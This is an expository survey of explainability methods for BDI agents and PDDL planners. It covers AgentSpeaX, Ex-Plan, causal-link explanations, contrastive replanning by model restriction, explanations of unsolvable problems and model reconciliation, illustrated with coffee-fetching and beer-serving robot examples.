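Winikoff and colleagues tried AgentSpeaX on a cleaning robot that checks one location after another and carries any garbage to a bin. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the program returned eight factors. Five are goals, such as carrying the garbage to the bin, and three are conditions. Two of the conditions, that there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was garbage at time 2, would contradict each other if the times were left out.

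But the answer is long for such a simple action. The third condition restates that there was garbage at time 2. The answer also includes factors from time 1 because the robot's plan for a clean location ends by posting the same goal again, so everything the robot does later counts as part of that plan. By the same rule, if the robot had passed twenty clean locations, the answer would list all twenty before mentioning the garbage. A foil could shorten the answer, but the published example does not use one.

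AgentSpeaX also has several restrictions:

- It works only with ground plans, in which specific values have replaced all the variables.
- Each step may appear in only one plan, so the programmer has to rename duplicates.
- It can follow simple rules by which an agent infers one belief from others, but not recursive rules or rules with negation.
- It does not yet cover plans that a new belief triggers.

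When AgentSpeaX has no information about an action's preconditions or effects, it leaves out the factors that would depend on them. Winikoff and colleagues argue that this can make an explanation less detailed but never wrong. But the missing condition may be the one the person wanted to know about.

The system is also unfinished. *The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, describes software that lets Jason agents record their own runs without changes to their programs. But the step that converts these records for the explainer does not exist yet, so Winikoff and colleagues translated the cleaning robot's trace by hand.

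Other agents can ask for explanations too. AgentSpeaX adds two message types to KQML, a language for communication between agents. An `AskWhy` message specifies a step, a time and, optionally, a foil. The sender suspends its current intention until it receives a `TellWhy` reply with the set of factors, which is empty if the step did not happen at that time. An agent can also send `TellWhy` unasked, and the receiver then just stores it. The receiver's programmer decides what it does with an explanation.

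### Ex-Plan: the event that ruled out the alternative

AgentSpeaX can report that a condition failed, but not what made it fail. Ex-Plan, by Davies and Esfandiari, looks for that event. Their main example is the household robot that finds no beer in the fridge and orders some. Three of its plans matter here, all for the goal `has(owner,beer)`:

| Plan | Context condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
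| p3 | `at(fridge)`, `available(beer,fridge)`, `not has(beer)` | takes a beer, then posts the goal again |
| p4 | `not at(fridge)` | moves towards the fridge, then posts the goal again |
| p5 | `at(fridge)`, `not available(beer,fridge)` | orders beer |

The owner asks why the robot ordered beer rather than getting one from the fridge. Ex-Plan answers in four steps:

1. *Find the real plan.* Ex-Plan follows the order back through the trace to the plan selection behind it, which is p5.
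2. *Choose a foil plan.* It searches the plan library for plans that contain the foil, `get(beer)`. Only p3 does. If there were several, Ex-Plan would take the one whose trigger and context condition are most similar to those of the real plan.
3. *Take the difference.* It lists the preconditions of the foil plan that the real plan does not share. A plan's trigger counts as a precondition here.
4. *Find the last event that made the foil impossible.* For each precondition on the list, it searches backwards from the selection of the real plan for the event that made the precondition false.

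Davies and Esfandiari give only `available(beer,fridge)` as the result of step 3. By their own definition, `not has(beer)` belongs on the list too, but it doesn't affect the explanation because it was true and step 4 finds no event for it. For `available(beer,fridge)`, step 4 finds the moment when the robot reached the fridge and dropped its belief that there was beer inside. The explanation is a short series of events in which the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge, selected p5 and ordered more.

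Besides the condition, this tells the owner when the robot changed its mind. But the method relies on several assumptions that fail when the examples are changed slightly.

*Similarity.* Suppose the robot could also get beer from a cellar, using a plan that requires it to be in the cellar and to believe there is beer there. One measure that Davies and Esfandiari suggest divides the number of preconditions two plans share by the number of distinct preconditions across the two. The fridge plan scores 2/5 and the cellar plan 1/5, so Ex-Plan would always answer about the fridge. If the owner meant the cellar, the answer would be true but would not address the question.

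A question can also compare alternatives at the same level, such as why the coffee agent got its own card rather than going to Ann's office. The real plan is the one for `getStaffCard`, and the foil plan is the one for `getOfficeCoffee`. The foil plan's only precondition is its trigger, so the difference is that the agent never adopted the goal of getting office coffee. Ex-Plan leaves out Ann's absence because that condition is one level higher. Winikoff's tree-based rules include it because they start where the two paths diverge.

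If the person asks why the agent used its own card rather than a colleague's, the difference is `colleagueAvailable`. But a colleague's card was available, and the agent preferred its own. No event ruled out the colleague's card, so Ex-Plan has nothing to report. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limit.

Step 4 works only if the belief changed during the run. The beer robot starts out believing that there is beer in the fridge. If it had never believed this, the trace would contain no event in which it dropped the belief, and step 4 would find nothing even though step 3 had found the right condition. In such cases, Winikoff's 2017 debugger reports that the condition has been false since the start.

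*A fixed plan library.* Ex-Plan assumes that the plan library does not change after the agent loads it. Jason agents can gain and lose plans while they run, so Ex-Plan might compare the agent's choice with a plan the agent did not have at the time. This should be easier to fix than the other problems, because the trace format already includes an event for each plan the agent loads. AgentSpeaX avoids the problem by recording which plans were available at each moment.

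Davies and Esfandiari tested Ex-Plan on the beer robot and two other programs, all running on a small interpreter they wrote. In one of the other two, a cleaning robot skips a crowded dining room, and Ex-Plan correctly finds two events: the report of heavy foot traffic and the robot's change of mind about which room came next. In the other, a self-driving car turns left instead of right after a traffic report. Ex-Plan finds that the car dropped its belief that its route went right, which is accurate, but a passenger would want to hear about the traffic. Ex-Plan can search further back for the cause of such an event only if the trace links the event to an earlier plan selection.

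### One log, several readers

A programmer can use a record of dropped beliefs and plan selections, but the beer robot's owner probably can't. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) therefore turn the log of a Jason agent into several accounts of the same run, each a list of events in English. The implementation level is for developers, the design level for software designers, and the domain level for end users.

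A mapping function builds the events of one level from those of the level below. For example, it combines the log entries "plan selected" and "intention created" into the single event "new intention" at the design level. An explanation function then links each event to its causes at the same level. At the implementation level, it explains an event by the most recent goal in the same intention. At the design level, it explains an action by an intention, and the intention by a goal. It traces a failed goal back to a failed intention, and the failed intention back to a failed action.

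The levels should agree, so if one event explains another at the design level, the log entries behind the first should explain those behind the second. The example functions from Yan and colleagues do not meet this requirement, because at the implementation level the log entries for goals can explain something but those for intentions never do. They describe their implementation-level function as a simple example that others could improve.

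To show how the accounts help with debugging, they planted two bugs in their own version of the beer robot:

- The robot does not open the fridge before taking a beer. Jason's console reports that the goal failed but gives no reason. The implementation-level account shows that the action `get(beer)` failed, though not that the fridge was closed.
- The robot does not update its beliefs after a delivery, so it orders beer again. The console shows only a second delivery. The account shows that the robot selected the plan for when no beer is available, which points to the missing update.

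In both cases the developer finds the clue by reading the account. The explanation function would have returned only the goal of getting the owner a beer.

End users are less well served. This version of the robot may serve at most ten beers a day, and it refuses when the owner asks for more. If a designer asks why it sent the refusal, the design-level explanation is that the robot had an intention to deal with the failure of the goal `has(owner,beer)`. This explanation omits the daily limit because the explanation function at this level does not link intentions to beliefs. The reason the owner would understand belongs to the domain level, where the event "request refused" would be traced back to "daily limit not validated".

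The prototype does not include that level. For each application, someone would first have to write down the events that matter to its users and what causes what, for instance from the developers' initial use cases. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the research, still leaves this for the future. The prototype also cannot explain why an agent did not do something. Yan and colleagues had not yet tested the framework with users when they published it in 2025.

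## How does a PDDL planning agent explain why an action is in its plan?

A PDDL planning agent has much less to look up when explaining its plan than a BDI agent, which can find many of its reasons in a goal-plan tree or an execution trace. In the coffee task, the PDDL agent returns three actions, `getOwnCard`, `goto(kitchen)` and `getCoffee(kitchen)`, at a total cost of 4, but the list doesn't record why it contains these actions and not others. The agent still has its planning model, so it can work out afterwards what each action contributes to the plan, and it can plan again under different conditions to find the cost of an alternative.

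### Six questions about a plan

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that a planning system should be able to answer:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later action that this one makes possible, or a comparison with what the person expected |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in the alternative, or evidence that it is no better |
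| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | A comparison of the two plans by that measure |
| Why can't you do that? | An argument that no plan exists |
| Why do I need to replan now? | The fact that the plan relied on and that no longer holds |
| Why don't I need to replan now? | Evidence that the change does not affect the rest of the plan |

Fox and colleagues warn against explanations that state the obvious. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of almost every action in a sensible plan, so it does not answer "why did you do that?". Someone who asks this believes the system has information they lack, and wants to find out what it is. Many planners choose actions using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, but reporting that estimate is no better because it would mean nothing to most users.

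"Why did you do that?" is also ambiguous. In a long plan, the person asking may not see which later action depends on this one. In a short plan, they can see the dependency for themselves, so they more likely mean "I would have done something else".

### What an action is for

A causal link connects an action to whatever needs its effect. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines it as a triple of a producer action, a fact and a consumer action, where the producer makes the fact true and the consumer has it as a precondition. If we treat the goal as a final consumer, the coffee plan has these links between its steps:

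```
getOwnCard          -- haveCard    -->  getCoffee(kitchen)
goto(kitchen)       -- at(kitchen) -->  getCoffee(kitchen)
getCoffee(kitchen)  -- haveCoffee  -->  goal
```

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, use such links to prove that a step is necessary. If CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) means that step *s* supplies the fact *p* to step *s′*, their two basic rules are:

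```
CR(s, g, goal)            ⇒  Nec(s)
CR(s, p, s′)  ∧  Nec(s′)  ⇒  Nec(s)
```

Using the kitchen machine is necessary by the first rule because it supplies the coffee. Fetching the card is then necessary by the second rule because it supplies what the machine needs. In English, the agent would answer, "I fetched my card because the kitchen machine needs one, and I used the machine to get coffee."

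Such answers are most useful when the two actions are far apart. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network. It reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for peak demand in the evening, when the load will be too high to reconfigure the network. An operator who saw only the afternoon's action might not know what it was for.

Planners that search forward from the initial state do not store causal links, but a program can compute them from the finished plan. Choosing among the explanations is harder. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their program on a plan for a smartphone assistant, with 26 ordinary steps and 21 abstract tasks that the planner had broken down into them. In about two seconds per step, the program found an average of 961 proofs, and for one step it found 8,147. One step can support several later ones, each of which supports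 others, so the number of proofs can grow exponentially with the step's distance from the goal. All the proofs are correct, but the program has no measure of which would be best for the user.

Calling a step "necessary" here means only that removing it would break this particular plan. A different plan might not need it. The agent's own card is necessary in this sense even though a colleague's card would have worked.

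The rules can even justify a wasteful action. In PDDL, a move has a starting place as well as a destination. The wasteful plan at cost 6 includes a move from the desk to the shop and another from the shop to the kitchen. The second move requires the agent to be at the shop, and the first move puts it there. Under the rules, the trip to the shop is therefore necessary, and the agent would explain that it went to the shop so that it could move from there to the kitchen.

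Causal links also explain the order of steps. The agent must fetch the card before it uses the machine, because the machine needs the card. No link connects fetching the card to walking to the kitchen, so if someone asks why the agent fetched the card first, it can correctly answer that the order made no difference. Seegebarth and colleagues add rules for steps that would undo a link. For example, if the agent buys its coffee at the shop, it must not walk away between arriving and paying.

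The same links help answer the two questions about replanning, because they show which facts the rest of the plan depends on. The agent has to replan if it loses its card on the way to the kitchen, but it can carry on if Ann returns to her office.

Fox and colleagues describe a similar check on an autonomous underwater vehicle. Its software kept a list of the facts and objects that the plan relied on, including the connections between waypoints. At time 215, the vehicle observed that two waypoints were not connected, although the plan required it to travel between them at time 401. The software could therefore identify the failed condition and the action it would block long before that action was due.

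### Planning again with the person's suggestion

Causal links cannot explain why the agent used its own card *rather than a colleague's*, because either card would supply `haveCard`. To answer, the agent has to find out what would have happened with the other card. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, do this by adding the foil to the planning model as a constraint and planning again. Their method, model restriction, works as follows:

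1. *Question.* The person asks a contrastive question, such as "why didn't you use a colleague's card?".
2. *Constraint.* The program turns the foil into a condition φ on plans. Here φ is that the plan must contain `getOthersCard`.
3. *Hypothetical model.* The program adds φ to the original model Π. Every plan for the new model, Π × φ, is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ.
4. *Hypothetical plan.* The original planner solves the new model, and a separate program checks the result against the original model.
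5. *Comparison.* The person sees the two plans side by side with their costs. Colours mark the actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

The person can then ask about the new plan or add another constraint. They have to phrase the question using the model's actions and objects, but they do not need a complete alternative plan in mind.

PDDL has no direct way to require or forbid an action, so Krarup and colleagues express the constraint through extra facts. To require `getOthersCard`, the program adds a fact that only this action makes true and includes it in the goal:

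```
(:action getOthersCard
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (colleagueAvailable)
  :effect (and (haveCard) (done-getOthersCard)
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))

(:goal (and (haveCoffee) (done-getOthersCard)))
```

To forbid an action, the program adds a fact that is true at the start and must still be true at the end, and makes the action delete that fact. The result is an ordinary planning problem, so any planner that can read the model can be used.

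With an optimal planner, three questions about the original coffee plan, which cost 4, give these results:

| Question | Constraint | Hypothetical plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you use a colleague's card? | Require `getOthersCard` | getOthersCard, goto(kitchen), getCoffee(kitchen) | 5 |
| Why did you get your coffee from the kitchen? | Forbid `getCoffee(kitchen)` | goto(shop), pay(shop), getCoffee(shop) | 8 |
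| Why didn't you get a pod from Ann's office? | Require `getPod` | None | – |

The first two answers include the size of the difference, which the BDI agent's valuings do not. A colleague's card would have been slightly worse, while the shop would have doubled the cost. However, the comparison can only cover what is in the model, and the model leaves out the taste of the coffee.

The BDI agent answers the third question better because it can reply that Ann was out. The planner only fails to find a plan, and finding the reason takes further work.

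Krarup and colleagues measured how long it takes to answer a question by planning again, using four standard sets of planning problems, including elevator scheduling and crew schedules for the International Space Station. For most problems and questions, the planner took about as long as it had for the original problem. An extra constraint can make a plan harder to find, but it can also rule out large parts of the search.

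### When the new plan misses the point

Suppose the person asks, "why didn't you go to the shop?" The obvious constraint requires the plan to include a move from the desk to the shop. The best plan that satisfies it is the wasteful one with cost 6, which only passes through the shop. The person presumably wanted to know about the plan that buys coffee there, which has cost 8.

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, ran into this problem with an earlier version of the method. In their example, two drivers deliver two packages to different places, using a truck each. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve and therefore suggests loading the first package into the truck that already holds the second. They tried several ways of planning around this suggestion:

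- *Require the action and plan from the start.* The planner swaps the packages and still uses both trucks.
- *Keep the original plan up to that point, perform the action, and replan the rest.* The new plan uses one truck. But in a variant where one driver starts a long walk away, this driver still makes the walk, and the deliveries take until time 186.
- *Replan the parts before and after the action separately.* The new plan uses one truck and the driver who is already there, and finishes at time 104.

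The last approach works best here, but Borgo and colleagues note that it can also lose the context that the user had in mind.

Krarup and colleagues tried to make the planner use the action a user suggests for a purpose. In their warehouse example, robots move pallets between shelves, and a user asks why the robot Tom did not set up shelf 4. When the plan is only required to include that action, Tom sets up the shelf but nobody uses it, and the duration rises from about 20 to 23. They then also required a chain of causal links from the action to a goal. The new plan takes 29, and in it Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again before delivering it, so setting up the shelf is part of a causal chain but still achieves nothing useful.

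A comparison of plans can also be accurate without revealing why an action was chosen. Fox and colleagues describe two rovers collecting data on a planet. When someone asks why Rover0 took a rock sample, they forbid Rover0 from taking it and plan again. Rover1 then does everything, and the mission's duration rises from 53 to 63. The user might then ask why Rover1 does everything. If they require Rover0 to do something, the planner only makes it drive. If they require Rover0 to do something that achieves a goal, the planner finds no plan.

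Three rounds of planning had not produced the reason, which is in the problem description. Rover0 cannot reach the soil site and does not carry the camera needed for the photograph, so the rock sample is the only task it can do.

Krarup and colleagues suggest that causal links could help explain the differences between two plans, since users in their second study wanted more than to see the differences highlighted. The agent might explain that without action *A* it needed another way to achieve *P*, and that *B* looked best. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) instead describes an algorithm that compares what a robot's knowledge base contains about two plans and narrates only the differences, which also shortens the account.

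### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues chose which constraints to support by collecting questions from people. They recruited 15 participants with no background in planning and showed them animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants watched each animation repeatedly and wrote down questions until they had no more. Together they wrote 168:

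| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 |
| Why do A at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why do A before B, or after it? | 10 |
| Why do A outside a certain period? | 6 |
| Why do A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why not do A within a certain period? | 2 |
| "What" and "how" questions, and questions about other matters | 17 |

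Model restriction covers every question type except the last, a total of 151 questions (89.9%). Krarup and colleagues classify all 151 as both contrastive and local (about a particular decision in the plan).

This figure depends partly on how they coded the questions. They read a question that asked only "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?", which makes every question of this kind contrastive. Only the 35 questions in the second row, about a fifth of the total, had to name a different action that the participant expected. For the other "why" questions, someone has to decide what the foil is, and the rover and coffee examples show how much can depend on that choice.

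The participants also knew the model, because the researchers had described each scenario in detail, and the hypothesis was specifically about people who know the model well. For the second and third animations, the researchers also told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. This instruction cannot explain the whole result, since 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation, which came without it, were "why" questions. But people who do not know the model may need to ask different questions. Krarup and colleagues report that users of an automated drilling system first asked general questions to check the model, and asked about particular actions only once they trusted it. They also cite a study of people assessing an agent in the game StarCraft, where over 70% of questions were "what" questions, mostly about hidden information.

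### Explaining the model and explaining the search

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes model-based from algorithm-based explanations of why a planner chose a plan. A model-based explanation uses the actions, the initial state and the goal, and would be the same for any planner that found the plan. An algorithm-based explanation describes the search itself, for example by displaying the tree of states the planner explored. Chakraborti and colleagues consider algorithm-based explanations useful to people who develop planners, and model-based ones useful to end users and to the people who write the models.

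Model restriction gives only model-based explanations. The constraint creates a new problem, which the planner solves from scratch. The result shows what the model permits but nothing about the original search, such as which branches the planner abandoned or which action it tried first. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cannot directly answer questions about the planning process.

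How much this matters depends on the planner. An optimal planner would have rejected the colleague's card whatever path its search took, because a plan of cost 4 existed, so the difference in cost is a real reason for the choice. But cost cannot explain a choice between equally good plans, such as whether to fetch the card before or after walking to the kitchen. That choice depends on the details of the search.

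Now suppose the planner guarantees only a valid plan and returns the one that uses the colleague's card, at cost 5. If someone asks why the agent did not use its own card, model restriction produces a plan of cost 4. This shows that the original choice was poor, but not what caused it. Perhaps the planner tried `getOthersCard` first and stopped at the first plan it found. Krarup and colleagues saw similar cases in their tests, where adding a constraint to a hard problem sometimes led to a significantly better plan. With such a planner, comparing plans can help someone decide whether to accept the plan, but it does not faithfully explain how the planner found it.

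Fox and colleagues point out that most planners choose by a fixed and repeatable rule, so a programmer can in principle find out why a planner made a particular choice. A BDI agent's plan selection is equally repeatable if it takes the first applicable plan, but the agent chooses among a handful of plans that a programmer has named, whereas a planner may compare thousands of unnamed states.

### "Why can't you?"

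Fox and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may be unable to use an action. The action's precondition may not hold, or it may lead to a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal.

The pod in the coffee task is an example of an unmet precondition, since Ann is out. Existing software can report this kind of obstacle.

Dead ends are harder to explain. In the warehouse, someone asks why Tom set up a shelf instead of picking up the pallet next to it. If Tom picks up the pallet, both robots are carrying one. They can unload only at a shelf that is ready, but none is, and a robot carrying a pallet cannot set one up. The planner therefore finds no plan. From this, the agent could conclude only that picking up the pallet would have made the goals impossible. It would need another method to explain why.

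Chakraborti and colleagues describe three such methods. Applied to the pod, they would give the following:

| Method | What it produces | Result for the pod |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | A change to the problem that would make it solvable | If Ann were in her office, I could get a pod. |
| Abstraction | A simpler version of the problem that is still unsolvable | A problem with only Ann and the pod, and no cards, money or shop |
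| Certificate | A proof that the agent can never reach the goal | A set of states that the agent cannot leave and that contains no goal state |

The certificate uses the set of all states in which Ann is out and the agent has not taken a pod. The initial state is in this set. Every action the agent can perform from a state in the set leads to a state in the set, because no action brings Ann back and the agent cannot take a pod without her. The goal now requires that the agent has taken a pod, so no state in the set satisfies it. The agent can therefore never reach the goal.

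This proof is short because a single fact blocks the plan. Certificates for realistic problems can be very complicated, and Chakraborti and colleagues recommend them for debugging rather than for end users. An excuse is much easier to understand, but it identifies what would have to change, which may not be what went wrong, particularly if several different changes would work.

### Recent work: conflicting goals, time and continuous change

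Often no single goal is impossible, but the person wants too many things at once. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, explain such problems through the conflicts between goals. Their example is a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, although dinner and the match are both in the evening. Their program computes two kinds of sets:

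- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that the agent cannot achieve together, but could if any one of them were dropped. Here it is {dinner, match}.
- A minimal correction set is a smallest set of goals to give up so that the agent can achieve the rest. Here there are two, {dinner} and {match}.

The agent answers "why can't I do all this?" with the conflict and "what would I have to give up?" with the corrections. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time for dinner, the agent answers that they would have to cancel the match.

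Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to translate the person's question into a formal one and the result back into English, while separate algorithms calculate the conflicts. They compared this with an interface of fixed questions and answer templates in a study with 131 people, who had 15 minutes to choose the most valuable combination from 19 goals. Out of a possible 27, the average score was 20.8 with the language models and 20.5 with the templates. The difference was not significant, but participants rated the language-model interface as more helpful.

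The language model correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91 of 100 sampled questions. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test whether its English explanations matched the computed conflicts. The explanations could be unfaithful, because the evaluation task had 224 minimal conflicts and the model had to select and summarise them.

Krarup and colleagues' method handles action durations and numeric quantities such as fuel. But planning with numeric quantities is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. So if the planner finds no plan that includes the person's suggestion, the agent cannot conclude that the suggestion is impossible.

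*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem in hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as the movement of a car. As before, the method adds the person's suggestion to the model and replans. If the planner finds no plan, a second program tries to prove that none exists within a fixed bound. With such a proof, the agent can say that no plan exists within that bound, not just that it couldn't find one.

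A person may not learn what the obstacle is even from a proof. In *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, Sarwar and Ray (2025) call the explanation of unsolvable problems "largely open and understudied". They argue that certificates and excuses suit automatic verification better than explanation. They instead look for waypoints, intermediate stages that any solution would have to pass through, and check whether the system can reach them. Having a pod is a waypoint for getting coffee from Ann's office, so the agent could explain that it had no way to get a pod. The person would still have to ask why, and the answer is that Ann is absent.

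## What if the person asking has a different picture of the task or of events?

Suppose the person waiting for coffee doesn't know that the kitchen machine needs a staff card. They see the planning agent fetch its card and wonder why it doesn't walk straight to the kitchen. The agent could answer that its plan costs 4 and using a colleague's card would cost 5. This is true, but doesn't help someone who thinks a plan with no card would cost 3.

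In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti and colleagues object to answers of this kind. They argue that in earlier work, planners mostly explained decisions in terms of their own model, on the assumption that this "soliloquy" would also help the listener. It may help an expert who is debugging the planner, but most people understand the task differently from the planner. The agent therefore needs an explainee model, which represents the task as the person understands it. Its explanation should correct whatever in that model makes the plan look wrong.

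### The reconciliation problem

A model reconciliation problem consists of the agent's model, the person's model and a plan π. The person's model is their picture of the agent's task. It can differ from the agent's model in the initial state, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. If C(π, *M*) is the cost of π in model *M* and C*(*M*) is the cost of an optimal plan in *M*, the agent needs to explain π when:

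```
C(π, agent)  = C*(agent)      π is optimal in the agent's model
C(π, person) > C*(person)     π is not optimal in the person's model
```

An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model. Each change must agree with the agent's model, and together they must reduce the gap between the cost of π and the optimal cost. Chakraborti and colleagues want explanations to have the following properties, which often conflict:

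- *Complete:* after the changes, π is optimal in the person's model.
- *Concise:* there are few changes, so the person can take them in.
- *Monotonic:* the explanation is complete and stays complete whichever of their remaining errors the person later corrects.
- *Computable:* the agent can find the explanation without too much effort.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest complete one. For the coffee task, it is a single change:

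`getCoffee(kitchen)` has the precondition `haveCard`.

Before the change, the person expects the agent to go to the kitchen and use the machine, at cost 3. After the change, that plan is invalid in the person's model too, and the agent's plan of cost 4 is optimal. In English, the agent would say that the kitchen machine needs a staff card. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch robot, which tucks in its arm before it drives off. That explanation also consists of one precondition missing from the person's model.

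Citing the causal link from fetching the card to using the machine would have given the same answer. Reconciliation adds a way to select the link the person is missing. It can also correct errors about actions that are not in the plan. If the person knew about the card but thought the machine in Ann's office worked without a pod, they would expect office coffee at cost 3. No causal link in the kitchen plan involves pods, but reconciliation would find the precondition missing from the person's model.

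A complete explanation can still leave the person with errors that matter later. Suppose they do not know about the card and also misunderstand the office machine. They know that Ann is out, and they think the machine works only when she is in. In fact, it works at any time but needs a pod, which the agent can get only from Ann. The person's model now has three errors:

1. The kitchen machine does not need a card.
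2. The office machine does not need a pod.
3. The office machine needs Ann to be in.

Correcting the first error is enough for a complete explanation, because the person already thinks office coffee is impossible. But if a colleague later mentions that the office machine works while Ann is away, the person will expect the agent to go there, at cost 3, and the kitchen plan will look wasteful again. A monotonic explanation therefore corrects the first two errors, which makes the third harmless.

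Defining the need for explanation by cost also leaves out some questions when two plans tie. Someone who knew about the card and the pod but wrongly believed that Ann was in would calculate that office coffee costs 4, the same as the agent's plan. The agent's plan is already optimal in their model, so by this definition there is nothing to explain, but they might still ask why the agent did not go to Ann.

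### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the agent starts with the person's model and changes it one step at a time towards its own. It checks whether its plan is optimal in each model it reaches, and stops at the first one where it is. It tries small sets of changes before larger ones, and prioritizes changes involving actions in its own plan or in the plan the person would expect. With the three errors above, it would begin with the one about the kitchen machine and finish after that change.

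To find the smallest monotonic explanation, the agent searches in the opposite direction, starting with its own model and introducing the person's errors. It looks for the largest set of errors it can safely leave uncorrected, and the explanation corrects the rest.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these searches on standard planning problems. They simulated each person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects, so no people took part. In four block-stacking problems where the models had ten differences, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three changes, and the monotonic ones three to five. In four logistics problems with five differences, even the minimally complete explanations had to include four or all five of the differences.

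The search can be slow because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every model it considers. On the block problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

A faster version replaces the optimality test with simpler checks, such as whether the plan works in the changed model and whether every action in it contributes a causal link. In two of the logistics problems, this version returned explanations with three changes, which cannot have been complete because the smallest complete explanation had five.

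### Finding out what the person thinks

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the agent has the person's model, written in PDDL, though they acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn this model. They also assume that the person can plan as well as the agent can. This second assumption is reasonable for fetching coffee, but in a large warehouse someone could know every relevant fact and still not see that a plan is optimal.

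The plan must also be optimal in the agent's own model, which excludes planners that guarantee only a valid plan. Sarwar questions whether explanations need optimal plans, particularly for hybrid systems, where no algorithm can find an optimal plan in every case.

Most later work tries to remove the assumption that the agent knows the person's model. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) describes two approaches from 2018. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati had the agent give an explanation that covers a set of models the person might have. If the coffee agent did not know whether the person was unaware of the card or of the pod, it would mention both. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati estimated the model from the foil in the person's question. For example, "why didn't you go straight to the kitchen machine?" suggests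 that the person does not know about the card.

The agent can also find the differences through conversation. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) proposes a method in which the agent sends its plan with a possible explanation. The person accepts it, says they already knew part of it, says why the plan would not work, or offers a more efficient plan. In the paper's example, block A is on block B, and the robot has to put B on A. Its plan has four actions, but the person thinks one is enough. The robot explains that it must be holding B before it can stack B on A. The person then suggests picking B up first, and the robot explains that it can do so only if nothing is on top of B.

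The person now agrees with the plan but still has a wrong precondition for taking one block off another. This error does not affect the plan's length, so the robot could notice it only in another task where it made a difference. Ho and Tran also assume perfect communication, truthful participants and a shared set of predicates, and their "human" is a second program with its own planner.

People are often unsure of what they believe. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) therefore represents the explainee model as probabilities over possible models, which are updated after every argument in a dialogue. Suppose the coffee agent considers four models, one for each combination of whether the person knows about the card and whether they know about the pod, and gives each a probability of 0.25. The person then argues, with 90% confidence, that the kitchen machine needs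 no card. If we ignore an adjustment for how people misjudge probabilities, the probabilities of the two models that fit this argument rise to 0.45 each, and those of the other two fall to 0.05 each.

This rule always sets the total probability of an argument to the latest stated confidence, so one confident remark can override everything the agent had inferred on that point. Tang and colleagues tested the method on dialogues with 184 people and found that it approximated their views better than earlier methods. However, the dialogues were about whether a fictional venue suited a company event, so the test does not show how well the method would recover someone's model of a plan.

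Another approach is to identify only the difference that matters for the current question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do this for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. When someone asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records in this order:

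1. Does the robot know this type of object?
2. Is the action available after all?
3. Has the robot located the object in its surroundings?
4. Does an unmet precondition block the action? If not, the robot has not been trained to do it.

The search stops at the first answer that explains the disagreement. For instance, if someone asks why the robot can't pour into a green mug, the answer may be that the robot does not believe it is holding a bottle.

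Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case where an object was missing from the robot's model, and 79% of the cases with an unmet precondition. Many of the mistakes came from obscure names, such as `ikea_bagganas` for a kitchen cabinet. With a dictionary of these names, accuracy on unmet preconditions rose to 92%. The same language model did much worse when given only the camera image and the question, so the robot's records were essential. The method explains why an action is unavailable, but not why a plan is optimal, which they leave for future work.

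An explainee model can also help the agent decide what to mention first. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) presents a method that measures how far the person's expectations differ from the robot's model and selects the statement that would most improve their understanding.

All these methods require the agent and the person to share some vocabulary. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on planning with models of people, has a chapter on agents whose internal concepts do not match the words people use. Such an agent first has to learn how to express its reasons in the person's terms.

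### When the agent is the one who is wrong

Model reconciliation moves the person's model towards the agent's. If the agent is mistaken, the explanation passes the mistake on to the person. The wheelchair robot therefore lets people object. If it does not open a drawer when asked because its model records the drawer as open, the person can tell it that the drawer is closed, and the software corrects the model.

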